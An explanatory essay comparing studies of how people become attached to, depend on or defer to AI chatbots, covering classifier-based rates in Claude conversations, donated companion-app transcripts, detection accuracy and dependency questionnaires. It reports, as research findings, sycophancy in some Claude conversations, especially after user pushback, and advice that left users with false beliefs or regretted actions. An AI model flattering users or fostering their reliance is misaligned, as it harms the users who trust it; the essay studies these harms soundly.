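In one example from the attachment schema, a user writes, "I need you to tell me I'm doing the right thing." The user adds that their sense of being a good person depends on what the AI thinks of them, that its approval makes them feel real, and that they spiral when it is neutral. The researchers rate this as severe attachment only if the user treats the AI as a companion or peer. If the user treats it as an authority, the attachment rating is zero.

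Suppose the user is about to move their father into a care home. They have talked to the chatbot every night for months, have given it a name and call it their closest friend. When they say they need to hear that they are doing the right thing, they want their friend to think well of them, and a doctor's reassurance would not replace that. Taken with the rest of the message, this is severe attachment. It is not authority projection, because the user has not said that the chatbot's judgement is better than their own.

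In another conversation, the user has never treated the chatbot as a friend but has told it several times that it understands ethics better than they do and that they will do whatever it decides. Here, the user is asking for a ruling when they write the same sentence. The attachment rating is zero, but authority projection is at least moderate. It could be severe if the user also apologises for questioning the AI and seeks its approval in the rest of their life.

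The sentence can also be ordinary. A user halfway through the care home's application form might type it impatiently to check that they are filling in the right section. On its own, that message would score zero for both.

The relationship matters because it affects what the user stands to lose if the AI disagrees. A user who treats the AI as an expert learns that they may be making a mistake, and can ask for a second opinion. If they treat it as a companion, they may feel that someone they love now thinks less of them, which a second opinion would not do much to help.

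A relationship that scores zero for attachment may still be unhealthy. In one of the schema's examples of no attachment, the user calls the AI wise, says they trust its judgement more than their own and asks it to just tell them what to do. This scores zero only because it belongs under authority projection, where the same user may score high. A high score on either schema does not establish harm. In its plain-language summary of the research, Anthropic calls these patterns "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not themselves disempowerment.

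Some users could also be missed by both relationship schemas. Suppose the person with the ageing father consults the chatbot as they might consult a priest, asking for one moral verdict after another, but never says that it knows better. They would score zero for attachment because they treat it as an authority, and zero for authority projection because they haven't ranked its judgement above their own. *Who's in Charge?* would probably catch this with another schema, which rates how far users hand their moral judgements to the AI.

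People can also stake their self-worth on someone they look up to. A disciple who feels worthless whenever the master disapproves has lost as much independence as a lover who feels the same way. Under the rules, being devastated when the AI disagrees is a sign of severe authority projection, so a researcher who used the attachment ratings to count co-dependent users would leave the disciple out.

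### What does not count as attachment

The rules warn against treating several common things as signs of attachment:

- **Disclosing trauma or other private troubles**, including illness, debt and family conflict.
- **Gratitude**, or a friendly tone while working on a task.
- **Feeling understood on one occasion**, even if the user says that nobody else sees them in the same way.
- **Long or frequent conversations.**
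- **Intellectual partnership**, including admiration for the AI's mind.
- **Turning to the AI in a crisis**, even a suicidal one.
- **Anger when the AI performs badly**, unless the user is so desperate that their identity seems to be at stake.

Any of these can occur alongside attachment, but the model needs further evidence, such as a user who prefers the AI to people for emotional support or whose self-worth depends on its replies. This is sensible because people tell doctors and helpline workers about their worst experiences without becoming attached to the listener. If disclosure were enough, almost everyone who used a chatbot to talk through a serious problem would appear attached to it.

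In their study of Replika and Character.AI conversations, Nguyen and colleagues label individual messages for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, including sharing personally meaningful information about one's private life. If a user writes that their parents' fighting has been hard on them, Nguyen and colleagues count this as one of those behaviours, but the rules in *Who's in Charge?* don't treat it as evidence of attachment.

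The two approaches also treat anger differently. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a man told a Replika chatbot that his wife had been unfaithful, and it replied by asking for his name. He was furious and demanded that it pretend to be human for once. Nguyen and colleagues label his anger as distress that the AI has departed from its expected role. Under *Who's in Charge?*, it would more likely count as frustration, because he had gone to the chatbot for advice and anyone might be angry at an adviser who had not listened.

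These results conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues do not think any one behaviour establishes overreliance, so they collect weak signs and look at how they combine. Disclosure, for example, means more if the user also says they no longer need to talk to their friends. *Who's in Charge?* aims to rate the whole conversation, so it has to be stricter about what counts. The number of conversations with a behaviour related to overreliance in one study should therefore not be compared with the number showing attachment in the other.

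### Statements and roles that fit more than one category

One example of severe functional dependence in the rules is a user with depression who talks to the AI every day and felt "panicked" and "lost" during an outage. That reaction is evidence of dependence. The user also says, "You're the only one who really gets me," which sounds like attachment and isn't evidence of dependence. A very similar remark appears under moderate attachment, where a user says that the AI understands them better than their therapist does.

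Since the ratings are separate, it makes sense to use both schemas and count the remark towards attachment and the outage towards functional dependence. Even then, a severe rating for dependence looks too high, because the user in the example maintains basic functioning and the severe level is for people who cannot function without the AI.

Researchers do not agree on what "dependency" means. *CoMPASS* (2026) uses a language model to play the user and tests whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided bonds with them. It separates attachment, shown by affectionate and often romantic language, from dependency, which means delegating decisions to the chatbot and using it as a substitute for human relationships. By that definition, someone who lets a chatbot choose their career shows dependency even if they would manage well without it. *Who's in Charge?* would treat the career decision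 as a delegated action and the preference for a chatbot over people as attachment. *CoMPASS* acknowledges that attachment and dependency often occur together in real conversations, but separates them to see whether chatbots resist one more readily than the other.

A user can be romantically attached to an AI and also defer to it. Treating the AI as a romantic partner is not authority projection unless the user says things like "You know what's best for me" or seeks the partner's permission before making decisions. *Who's in Charge?* describes a group of conversations in which users called the AI "Daddy", "Mommy" or "husband" and sought its approval for daily activities and health decisions.

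The attachment schema gives a zero to users who defer to the AI as an authority, so a woman who loves and obeys her AI husband could score lower for attachment than one who loves him and argues with him. It would be more sensible to ignore her obedient statements when rating attachment and still count the loving ones.

Both schemas can miss affection for a parental figure. The authority schema covers users who treat the AI as a parent, but its example is someone who feels lost without the parent's guidance. Someone who saw GPT-4o as a mother might have wanted comfort from it and ignored its advice. On a strict reading, they would score zero on both schemas, because they would not have ranked its judgement above their own or described a relationship between equals.

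A user can give a chatbot several roles in one conversation. Nguyen and colleagues describe a user who treated a chatbot called Gackt as a confidant, a friend and an adviser on problems with a boyfriend. The user suggested dating Gackt instead, and warned that they would hold it responsible if they broke up with the boyfriend and things went badly. The warning shows how much Gackt's advice mattered to the user, but the user was not saying that its judgement was better than their own.

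Nguyen and colleagues can record this mixture because they allow for deference within a companion relationship. For example, a user who lets a companion decide whether their feelings are justified shows emotional deference. The rules in *Who's in Charge?* are clearer when a user keeps the AI in one role, but the message-by-message approach works better when the role keeps changing.

### Roleplay

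All of these judgements assume that users mean what they write, which may not be true in roleplay. A user who writes "I submit to you, Master" could be deferring to the AI or playing a servant in a fantasy story.

*Who's in Charge?* excludes roleplay and fiction from functional dependence, but its schemas for attachment and authority projection have no such exclusion. Its description of users who call the AI "Master" includes creative roleplay, pet-play, and comments in computer code such as "Problem solved, my master". It also includes users who deferred to the AI on real decisions about relationships and money, so the word "Master" alone does not show whether a user actually defers to the AI.

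Sometimes the user did not choose the terms of the relationship. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines the descriptions that set up chatbot characters and their relationship with the user before a conversation begins. Some characters are family members or explicitly just friends. Others are controlling or coercive, and these are often lovers. A user who gives in to a jealous boyfriend character may only be following the plot.

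Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this by reading all 155 transcripts in their collection and removing the 41 that contained only storytelling. That avoids the most obvious mistakes, but roleplay and sincere conversation often appear in the same transcript. One of the 12 conversations in which they found relational harm centres on a fictional break-up, with the chatbot playing the user's former partner.

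Removing all roleplay would exclude too much. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who set up a romantic roleplay and then talked about apparently real relationship problems and mental health crises that they could not discuss with anyone they knew. The best evidence is probably what users write when they step out of character, and whether they react to a conversation reset with annoyance at losing the scene or grief for a partner.

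### Whether romance is severe by definition

The most questionable rule in the attachment schema counts explicitly romantic relationships as severe. It describes them as involving declarations of love, treating the AI as a partner or soulmate, self-worth that depends on the connection, and an emotional life organised around it. The rules do not specify whether a user must show all of these or only one.

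If one is enough, a user who tells a chatbot "I love you" every night gets the highest rating, even if they have close friends and a secure sense of their own worth. This conflicts with the definition of severe, which requires the user's worth and identity to have become enmeshed with the AI, and with a guideline that other relationships and an independent identity suggest a lower rating. The user in the schema's example is in love, but they also feel devastated by a neutral reply and believe they are lovable only if the AI responds warmly. They would deserve a severe rating even if they saw the AI as just a friend.

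Nguyen and colleagues do not regard intimacy with an AI as a problem in itself. They classify treating the AI as a romantic partner as one way of treating it as a genuine companion, and see little cause for concern unless it comes with something else, such as dependence or exclusivity.

If "severe attachment" covers everyone in a romance with a chatbot, it no longer separates people whose self-worth depends on the AI from people who are simply in love, and any figure for how common it is may include some of both. This stricter rule might still be reasonable in a system that looks for people at risk, because someone who falls in love with a chatbot has given a company's product a great deal of influence over them.

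It would be better to record the romance as the role the user has given the AI, and ask separately whether their self-worth depends on it. If a user says "I love you, goodnight" to a chatbot and mentions going to a friend's birthday party during the last outage, they are attached to it, but nothing they have said suggests co-dependency.

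## What recorded conversations show about each pattern

*Who's in Charge?* applies its rules to a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude in Anthropic's consumer app between 12 and 19 December 2025. No researcher read them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user meant harm. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample.

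Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation on every schema and wrote short descriptions of what users did. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative quotations rather than users' exact words. This protects privacy, but the paper's accounts of users are model-written summaries of model-written notes. The researchers noticed during development that the summaries did not always match the transcripts.

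### How common each pattern was

The table gives the rates that Anthropic published. Vulnerability, which concerns the user's circumstances, is there for comparison.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Functional dependence | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
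| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

In this sample, that comes to roughly 1,250 conversations with severe attachment, 600 with severe functional dependence and 380 with severe authority projection. These shares are small, but they amount to many conversations when a chatbot is widely used. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the same rates, about 83,000 conversations a day would show severe attachment and 26,000 would show severe authority projection.

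The table shows attachment as three times as common as authority projection, which covers only the deference that users announce. The same study contains evidence of much more deference that users don't announce. Its schema for handing over value-laden decisions picked out 13,172 conversations at the moderate or severe level, about 24 times the 539 in the analysis of authority projection. In one group of conversations, people asked Claude what to say before nearly every message to someone they were interested in. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying, and users sent the messages with few or no changes.

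Asking for advice is more common still. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, the person asked what they should do in their own life, most often about health, work, relationships or money. Many of these people will have ignored the answer, so the 6% doesn't measure deference. The share who follow the AI's advice lies somewhere between the 6% who ask for it and the 1 in 3,900 who declare the AI their superior, but neither study measures it.

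In the authority row of the table, severe cases outnumber moderate ones by about two to one, whereas the other patterns become rarer as they become more serious. This may be because a striking word such as "Master" is enough to get a conversation rated severe, in which case the rating partly measures vocabulary.

### The roles people gave Claude

In the 539 authority conversations, users most often treated Claude as an expert, mentor or adviser. They called it "Sensei" or "Maestro" and asked it to direct their careers and relationships. Many of those whom the model rated moderate still argued with Claude's recommendations or corrected its mistakes, so even users who give Claude such titles may keep some of their own judgement.

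In the next most common group, users placed themselves above Claude, for instance by requiring it to call them "Master". These users should score zero under the rules, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier included them in error, so the true rate of authority projection is probably lower than the published one. In the remaining groups, users treated Claude as an owner or master, a spiritual authority, or a parent or partner.

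The researchers analysed 4,150 conversations that showed moderate or severe attachment. Claude's most common roles were substitute therapist and romantic partner, followed by friend and adviser. In the vast majority of these conversations, the user was attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had invented.

The therapist role doesn't fit the schema well, because the rules reserve attachment for relationships between equals, and people generally go to a therapist expecting the therapist to understand something they don't. Some of these users may have treated Claude as a friend who listened well. Others may have both relied on it for support and deferred to it, in which case the most common form of attachment in the data includes some deference.

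Some users in romantic relationships with the AI gave it a name, recorded anniversaries and kept "memory files" so that the relationship would carry over into new conversations. In more than half of one group of severe cases, the user said explicitly that the relationship was real and not roleplay.

Two quite different groups received the same moderate rating. People in the first described Claude as the only one they could talk to, and about half of them said this was a problem but carried on anyway. People in the second repeatedly came back for reassurance ("does he care?"), but most of them regarded Claude as a tool and mentioned friends, partners or therapists. People in the first group seem to be at far greater risk of harm.

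People showed functional dependence by asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first". About a quarter of the 3,850 moderate or severe cases involved people whose human support was absent, estranged or rejected. Most had some support with gaps, and a smaller number had plenty. One of the severe groups was people in exclusive romances with the AI who panicked at message limits. These people could also score high for attachment, so adding up the table's rows would count some conversations twice.

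### Signs of actual harm

A risky conversation may do no damage, so the researchers looked separately for signs that damage had occurred. For false beliefs, they looked for users who had adopted the belief, some of whom had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. For actions, the sign was usually regret, as when users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things".

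*Who's in Charge?* found signs of harm to beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) and to actions in 0.018% (about 270). It found no signs of harm to value judgements. The researchers regard these figures as a lower bound, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice has no particular reason to go back and say so.

Among conversations that carried at least a moderate risk, they then measured how often signs of actual harm appeared at each level of the four amplifying factors. These signs were more common at higher levels of every factor, and the links were strongest for authority projection and attachment. This counts against treating deference as the safe category. On this evidence, harm is more common both among people who sincerely call the AI a mentor and among those who call it a husband, even though the first may look more sensible.

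It is unclear how strong this evidence is. Fewer than a thousand conversations showed signs of harm, and the authority analysis covered only 539, so the overlap must be small. Harm also comes to light through what users report, and somebody who tells Claude "you know best" is probably more likely than most to report back. Part of the link may therefore come from talkative users supplying both kinds of evidence. The two measures may also overlap, since "you've opened my eyes", which the researchers give as a sign that a user has adopted a false belief, is itself close to calling Claude an authority.

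Nor does the finding extend to people like the taxpayer, who defer without saying so.

Users' own ratings would not have revealed the problem. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that people had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not yet know they had been misled.

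In the same feedback, both the risks and the amplifying factors became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or fewer people may have written in about simple failures as the models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

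Arguing with the AI protects users less than one might hope. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic used a model to look for sycophancy and found it in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. In the authority schema, pushback reasonably counts as a sign that someone is keeping their own judgement, but a user who objects until Claude agrees, and then treats the agreement as a second opinion, has learned very little.

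### How accurate the ratings are

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven schemas, including the three for the risks themselves. The researchers deliberately included additional severe cases. Of the model's 350 ratings, 260 matched the person's exactly (74%), 77 differed by one level and 13 differed by more. The main text of *Who's in Charge?* reports this as over 95% "within one severity level".

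Agreement within one level is a weak standard on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of none, mild and moderate, and would fail only on severe cases. It would score 75% if the test ratings were split evenly among the four levels. In ordinary traffic, where severe attachment appears in one of every 1,200 conversations, it would score over 99.9% while missing every severe case.

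Exact agreement is the better test. It was highest for authority projection, functional dependence and attachment, and lower for the schema on handing over actions, which is encouraging for the patterns that matter most here. But each schema had only 50 test ratings, spread over four levels, so the test must have included few severe attachment cases. There was also only one human labeller, so we can't tell how often a second would have agreed.

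Errors of one level can matter a good deal. Opus rated attachment as moderate in about 3,000 conversations and severe in 1,250. If it gave a severe rating to one in ten conversations that deserved a moderate one, around 300 of the severe cases would be mistakes.

Rare false alarms matter even more for authority projection. Opus read about 110,000 conversations and rated some 380 as severe. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in every 500, about 220 of the 380 would be errors. A test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error that rare, and some errors of this kind did occur in conversations where users made Claude call them "Master".

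The screening step, however, lowers the figures. In a check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 9% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one amplifying factor, so the full study will have missed some real cases.

The rates show that severe cases are uncommon, though they occur more often than once in 10,000 conversations if the classifier is roughly right. The rates aren't reliable enough to rank Claude against another chatbot, or to say with much confidence whether severe attachment is really twice as common as severe dependence. The stricter rule for romance makes attachment and dependence even harder to compare.

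### Users, messages and conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. *Who's in Charge?* cites over 800 million weekly users, which would make 0.15% about 1.2 million people.

Claude's 1 in 1,200 is 0.08%, and ChatGPT's percentage is nearly twice that, but the two can't be compared directly because they count different things. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot in a week, and each has five conversations of ten messages. Fifteen of them are attached to it, and each of the 15 shows it in two conversations, in five messages of each.

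- Counting **users**, the rate is 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%.
- Counting **conversations**, it is 30 in 50,000, or 0.06%.
- Counting **messages**, it is 150 in 500,000, or 0.03%.

The 15 people are the same in each of these lines. If they talked to the chatbot ten times as often as everyone else, as some attached users might, the rate for conversations could rise above the rate for users.

The definitions also differ. OpenAI looks for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, so its definition already includes some of the harm. The Claude schema measures how far a user's identity has become tied to the AI, whether or not those other parts of their life have suffered. A contented user who loves Claude and still sees their friends could count under the Claude schema but not under OpenAI's definition.

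An earlier Anthropic study, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), covered about 4.5 million conversations. After excluding writing tasks such as stories and blog posts, researchers classed 2.9% of the total as "affective", meaning that people came to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons. Most of these conversations were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the total, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%, partly because Claude is trained to discourage it.

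The 2.9% figure measures what people came for. A woman who asks how to tell her brother she can't lend him money is having an affective conversation, but she may feel nothing for Claude. The low figure for companionship doesn't rule out attachment, because Anthropic noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship even though the person hadn't come for that.

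The study also compared users' first three messages with their last three and found that their tone usually became slightly more positive. This is mildly reassuring, but people tend to open with the problem and may sound calmer later only because they have moved on to the details. Anthropic did not follow users across conversations, which it said made emotional dependency difficult to study.

### Why most flags for a rare pattern can be wrong

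OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially, because small differences in how it measures something so rare have a large effect. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

An example with assumed error rates shows how large the effect is. If 0.15% of 100,000 users are attached in the way that concerns the company, that is 150 people. The detector in this example catches 95% of them and correctly clears 99% of everyone else, which is better than most tests of human feelings.

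It flags about 143 of the 150 attached users and 1% of the other 99,850, or about 999 people. So only about one in eight of the roughly 1,141 flags is correct.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags much more than catching the last few real cases does. If the detector cleared 99.9% of unattached users, it would raise only about 100 false flags, and nearly six in ten flags would be correct. If it instead caught all 150 attached users but still cleared only 99% of the rest, the share of correct flags would barely change.

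The same arithmetic affects estimates of how common attachment is. A company that counted flags would report 1.14% instead of 0.15%. It could correct for this if it knew the detector's error rates very precisely. If it believed that the detector correctly left 98.9% of unattached users unflagged when the true figure was 99%, its corrected estimate would be about 0.04% instead of 0.15%.

The effect of a wrong flag depends on how the company responds. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require more evidence. Gently asking the seven wrongly flagged people how they are doing would do them very little harm, but cutting them off from a chatbot they find supportive could do real harm.

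### Deference inside companion relationships

Nguyen and colleagues studied people who had chosen a companion app, whereas most people open Claude to get something done. An earlier project had surveyed 303 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, and 167 of them agreed to donate their chats. After removing people who sent only screenshots, and transcripts that contained only storytelling, the researchers had 114 transcripts from 110 adults.

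The Taxonomy of Relational Risks combines the 14 overreliance behaviours with 35 kinds of relational harm. Three to five people labelled each transcript message by message, keeping only the labels that a majority supported. They counted something as harm only if the transcript connected it to the AI. A user's misery about other events in their life didn't count just because they told the chatbot about it.

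At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%).

The 63.2% includes transcripts in which only a single message qualified, so it does not mean that nearly two-thirds of these people relied on a chatbot too much. The most common behaviours were treating the AI as a genuine companion and sharing private details. One person who was counted as treating the AI as a companion had asked it about its "life as a spy". The behaviours closest to the researchers' own definition of overreliance were rare. Five transcripts contained a claim that the AI was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable, five suggested that the user needed other people less, and one showed a user returning compulsively.

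The behaviour was also very unevenly distributed. It appeared in about 10% of users' messages overall. Among the 72 transcripts that had any, the typical one had four such messages. The top five contained 61% of the total, so an average would describe hardly any of these users.

Two of the behaviours matter most for deference. Parasocial trust means asking for the AI's opinion on one's personal life or treating that opinion as a credible guide. Emotional deference goes further and gives the AI real authority over a personal judgement. The table shows how often the five most common behaviours occurred and how often the researchers found them alongside a harm.

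| Behaviour | Transcripts (of 114) | Times labelled | Pairings with harm | Pairings per 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine companion | 58 | 457 | 27 | 6 |
| Sharing private life | 35 | 608 | 26 | 4 |
| Parasocial trust | 22 | 201 | 21 | 10 |
| Emotional dependence | 16 | 178 | 25 | 14 |
| Emotional deference | 13 | 87 | 20 | 23 |

Emotional deference had the fewest pairings of the five patterns, but it was also by far the rarest. Relative to how often each pattern occurred, it ranks first. Simply treating the AI as a companion, which most people would find strange, ranks near the bottom.

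The figures in that last column have several limitations. One message can be paired with several harms, so the figures are not percentages of messages. The researchers' examples of harm alongside emotional deference come from just four users. The list of harms also includes "dependency", which overlaps with the behaviours. One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples of dependency is a user who thanked her chatbot, Lexa, and said that talking had made her feel better, which sounds more like a conversation that went well. Leaving out the dependency pairings reduces the figure for emotional deference from 23 to 16 per 100, which is still the highest of the five.

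In six of the 12 harmful transcripts, the chatbot was acting at least partly as an adviser, therapist or dating coach. One man used a character called Psychologist to interpret changes in his relationship with a girl he liked, and asked whether he should still try to spend time with her. A woman who had been unfaithful asked Ella Dating Coach whether to let her partner go. These transcripts show that people go to companion apps for guidance as well as affection, and that some of those who came to harm had sought guidance. They can't show that advice is riskier than romance, because the researchers do not report how many of the other 102 transcripts involved an adviser.

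Lexa's user asked the chatbot whether repeating the same mistakes made her a bad person. Deferring to a chatbot on this kind of question is harder to justify than deferring to it about tax, because it has heard only one side of the story and has no record of accuracy on such questions. She also told Lexa that she would always love it. If she meant it, she may have found its answer harder to dismiss than a stranger's, though the transcripts don't test this.

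Harm did not always come from bad advice either. When Lexa encouraged the same user to see a therapist, the user replied that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The researchers reasonably linked her distress to the exchange, but many careful human friends would have made the same suggestion. Another user told her AI partner, Alaric, that she felt guilty for not making enough time for it, though it had only expressed support and admiration. These cases have little in common except that the transcripts show someone feeling worse.

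### Whether a model can spot these behaviours

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours. They ran Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7 on their own computers so that no private chats went to an outside company. They gave each model one message, with up to five messages before and after it, and had it output yes or no for one behaviour at a time.

The researchers scored the answers mainly with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right (precision) with the share of real cases found (recall). A score of 1 is perfect. They called a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 for the behaviour and at least 0.80 when averaged with its F1 for messages without the behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions met both thresholds.

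Emotional deference was among the easier patterns to detect, at 0.93, and parasocial trust reached 0.91. Treating the AI as a companion only just passed at 0.70, probably because affection towards a chatbot looks like ordinary politeness. The two patterns that failed, needing other people less and returning compulsively, are among those a worried relative would most want to know about. They had only six examples between them, and no model found any.

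The scores overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers tried many combinations for each behaviour and reported the best, and for rare behaviours the best score may be partly due to luck. One detector scored perfectly at identifying users who said they felt less alone, but that behaviour appeared only seven times in the collection.

The other problem is again the base rate. Users treated the AI as a companion in one in five of the test messages, but in only about 3.6% of their messages in the actual transcripts. The best detector for this behaviour was right in 63% of its flags during testing. If it caught the behaviour and wrongly flagged other messages at the same rates in the transcripts, only about 20% of its flags would be right. The real figure might be higher, because half of the test messages without the behaviour were deliberately difficult, but Nguyen and colleagues caution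 that the test results do not show how precise the detectors would be in normal use.

### What a single transcript leaves out

All of these studies draw only on what people type. If the taxpayer's figure is wrong, the penalty letter arrives months later, and the conversation still looks like a success. A person who has stopped calling their friends may never mention it to the chatbot, and their conversations may look the same whether they stopped because they moved to a new city or because the chatbot is easier company.

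Transcripts also don't show whether a user who took Claude's advice would have done the same thing without it, or whom they would have asked instead. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking personal guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, a friend or a professional. The other 78% may have had no such support, or may not have thought it worth mentioning.

Following users over time would help with some of this. *Who's in Charge?* looks at each conversation separately, so a hundred pleasant chats with one user count as a hundred mild cases or as none, and the researchers cannot tell whether that user is growing more attached or losing interest. The donated companion chats should be better for tracking change because they can cover many sessions, but only 63 of the donors had files with usable dates, and half of those histories covered no more than a few hours.

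## What questionnaires and population surveys show

Researchers have written several questionnaires to ask users about what transcripts leave out. Most produce a single score for dependence, but the LLM-D12 produces two, for patterns similar but not identical to deference and attachment.

### How the LLM-D12 works

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale of twelve statements about the language model a person uses most, developed with 526 people in the UK. Six statements measure "instrumental dependency", or relying on the model for decisions and mental work. One of these is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions." The other six measure "relationship dependency", or treating the model as a companion, and include "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone."

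People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral option. The ratings for each half add up to a score between 6 and 36. One relationship statement, about using the model solely as a tool, counts in reverse, so a 6 becomes a 1.

An analyst who consults a chatbot about every decision at work and feels nothing for it might score 29 for instrumental dependency and 6 for relationship dependency. A widower who talks to one every evening but makes his own decisions might score 9 and 26. Both total 35, so a researcher could not tell them apart from the total alone.

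Neither score is a diagnosis. Yankouskaya and colleagues think that dependency on a language model does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong, and they set no threshold for dependency. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) likewise describes the scale as measuring reliance and emotional attachment rather than clinical addiction.

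### Whether the two halves measure different things

Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of correlated answers. Suppose people who feel less confident without the chatbot also tend to say they turn to it first for decisions, but are only slightly more likely than others to treat it as a companion. The simplest explanation is that the first two answers reflect one underlying tendency, or factor, and the third reflects another. Exploratory analysis searches for such groups, and confirmatory analysis then checks how well a proposed grouping reproduces the correlations in the data.

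Yankouskaya and colleagues began with 26 statements on four themes. They explored the answers of half their participants, dropped 14 statements that performed badly or did not fit, and arrived at two factors. In the other half, two factors explained the answers far better than one. This is good evidence against a single "AI dependency", though the division is neat partly because they dropped statements that blurred it.

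The two tendencies still overlap a good deal. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between them was about 0.71 in the English study. It was about 0.57 among the 386 people who took the Spanish version, as reported in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026). People who lean on a chatbot for decisions are therefore more likely than others to treat it as a companion, and the analyst and the widower are unusually pure examples of one tendency or the other.

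One common test of distinctness squares this correlation to get the share of variation that the two factors have in common. A factor passes if it explains more of the variation in its own statements than it shares with the other factor. In the English study, the instrumental half barely passed, explaining 0.504 of the variation in its own statements and sharing 0.503 with the other half. A second test, which compares correlations between the halves with correlations inside them, gave 0.59 in the UK and 0.65 in Spain, both well below the usual limit of 0.85. The halves look more distinct in Spain on the first test but in the UK on the second, so the studies can't show where the two patterns overlap more.

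The Spanish halves had reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 and 0.91 in the English version. Reliability here means that a person's answers within each half tend to rise and fall together, not that they are true, and researchers can raise it by asking nearly the same thing twice. Two of the six relationship statements begin "It helps me feel less alone", and in the English study these two were the most closely tied to the relationship factor. Someone who is very fond of a chatbot but was never lonely would disagree with both and score up to ten points lower as a result.

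The two-factor model also fits the Spanish data less well than the English. One standard measure of error was 0.10, above the 0.08 that Yankouskaya and colleagues treat as the upper limit for an adequate fit. Tran and colleagues reply that this measure is often too high for simple models, but the same model scored 0.076 in the English study. *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model dependency scale* found the same two factors among 402 users, and they also appeared in an Arabic version. The division into two factors therefore seems sound, even if the twelve statements measure it imperfectly.

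Two factors may also be too few. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people. The scale separately measures emotional closeness to an AI, social substitution (talking to the AI instead of people), and the belief that an AI deserves moral consideration. The LLM-D12 combines closeness and substitution, which is a drawback because a user can feel close to a chatbot and still see their friends, while substitution is much nearer to what people worry about.

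### Why the scores are not measures of deference or co-dependency

None of the six instrumental statements is about whether the chatbot's judgement is better than the user's own. Two are about confidence and unease when deciding without the chatbot, which is closer to functional dependence. Others are about losing track of time and enjoying tasks more. The statement closest to deference is about turning to the chatbot for support with decisions the user could make alone, but a user can ask for support and then ignore it. One of the original 26 statements, labelled "less credible than me", apparently did compare the two judgements. It had the worst result in the first quality check, and the researchers dropped it.

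Deference is also hard to measure by asking people about themselves. The taxpayer who copies a chatbot's figure without checking it may feel confident and at ease, and could score low on both halves. People also usually don't know when they have accepted a wrong answer.

Questionnaires are better suited to attachment, since people know best whether they feel less alone. But the relationship half has no items on whether a user's self-worth depends on the AI, so a high score is not evidence of co-dependency. It also omits distress at separation and the use of the AI as a secure base, two of the four markers of attachment in the strict sense. It does count sharing details of one's private life, which under the rules in *Who's in Charge?* is not a sign of attachment.

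The two studies also give little evidence of what else distinguishes people who score high on each half. In Spain, trust in the model and internet addiction each predicted both scores about equally well. In the UK, both were more closely linked to instrumental dependency than to relationship dependency. In both countries, people who used the model mainly on a phone had higher relationship scores than computer users, with no clear difference in instrumental scores. This suggests that the two halves measure different habits. But neither study measured loneliness, the most obvious thing to compare with a score for companionship.

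### Scales based on addiction

Several questionnaires are based on the criteria for addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 items drawn from the DSM-5 symptoms of gaming disorder, including preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control and tolerance (needing more of something to get the same effect). A six-item scale for conversational AI adapts an existing test for social media addiction.

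Tran and colleagues object that such scales usually combine different kinds of reliance into one measure of severity. Someone who uses a chatbot intensively to work faster may get the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. Both might report, for example, that they think about it often and are irritable when it is down, though the first may only have a deadline and the second may have nobody else to talk to at the time.

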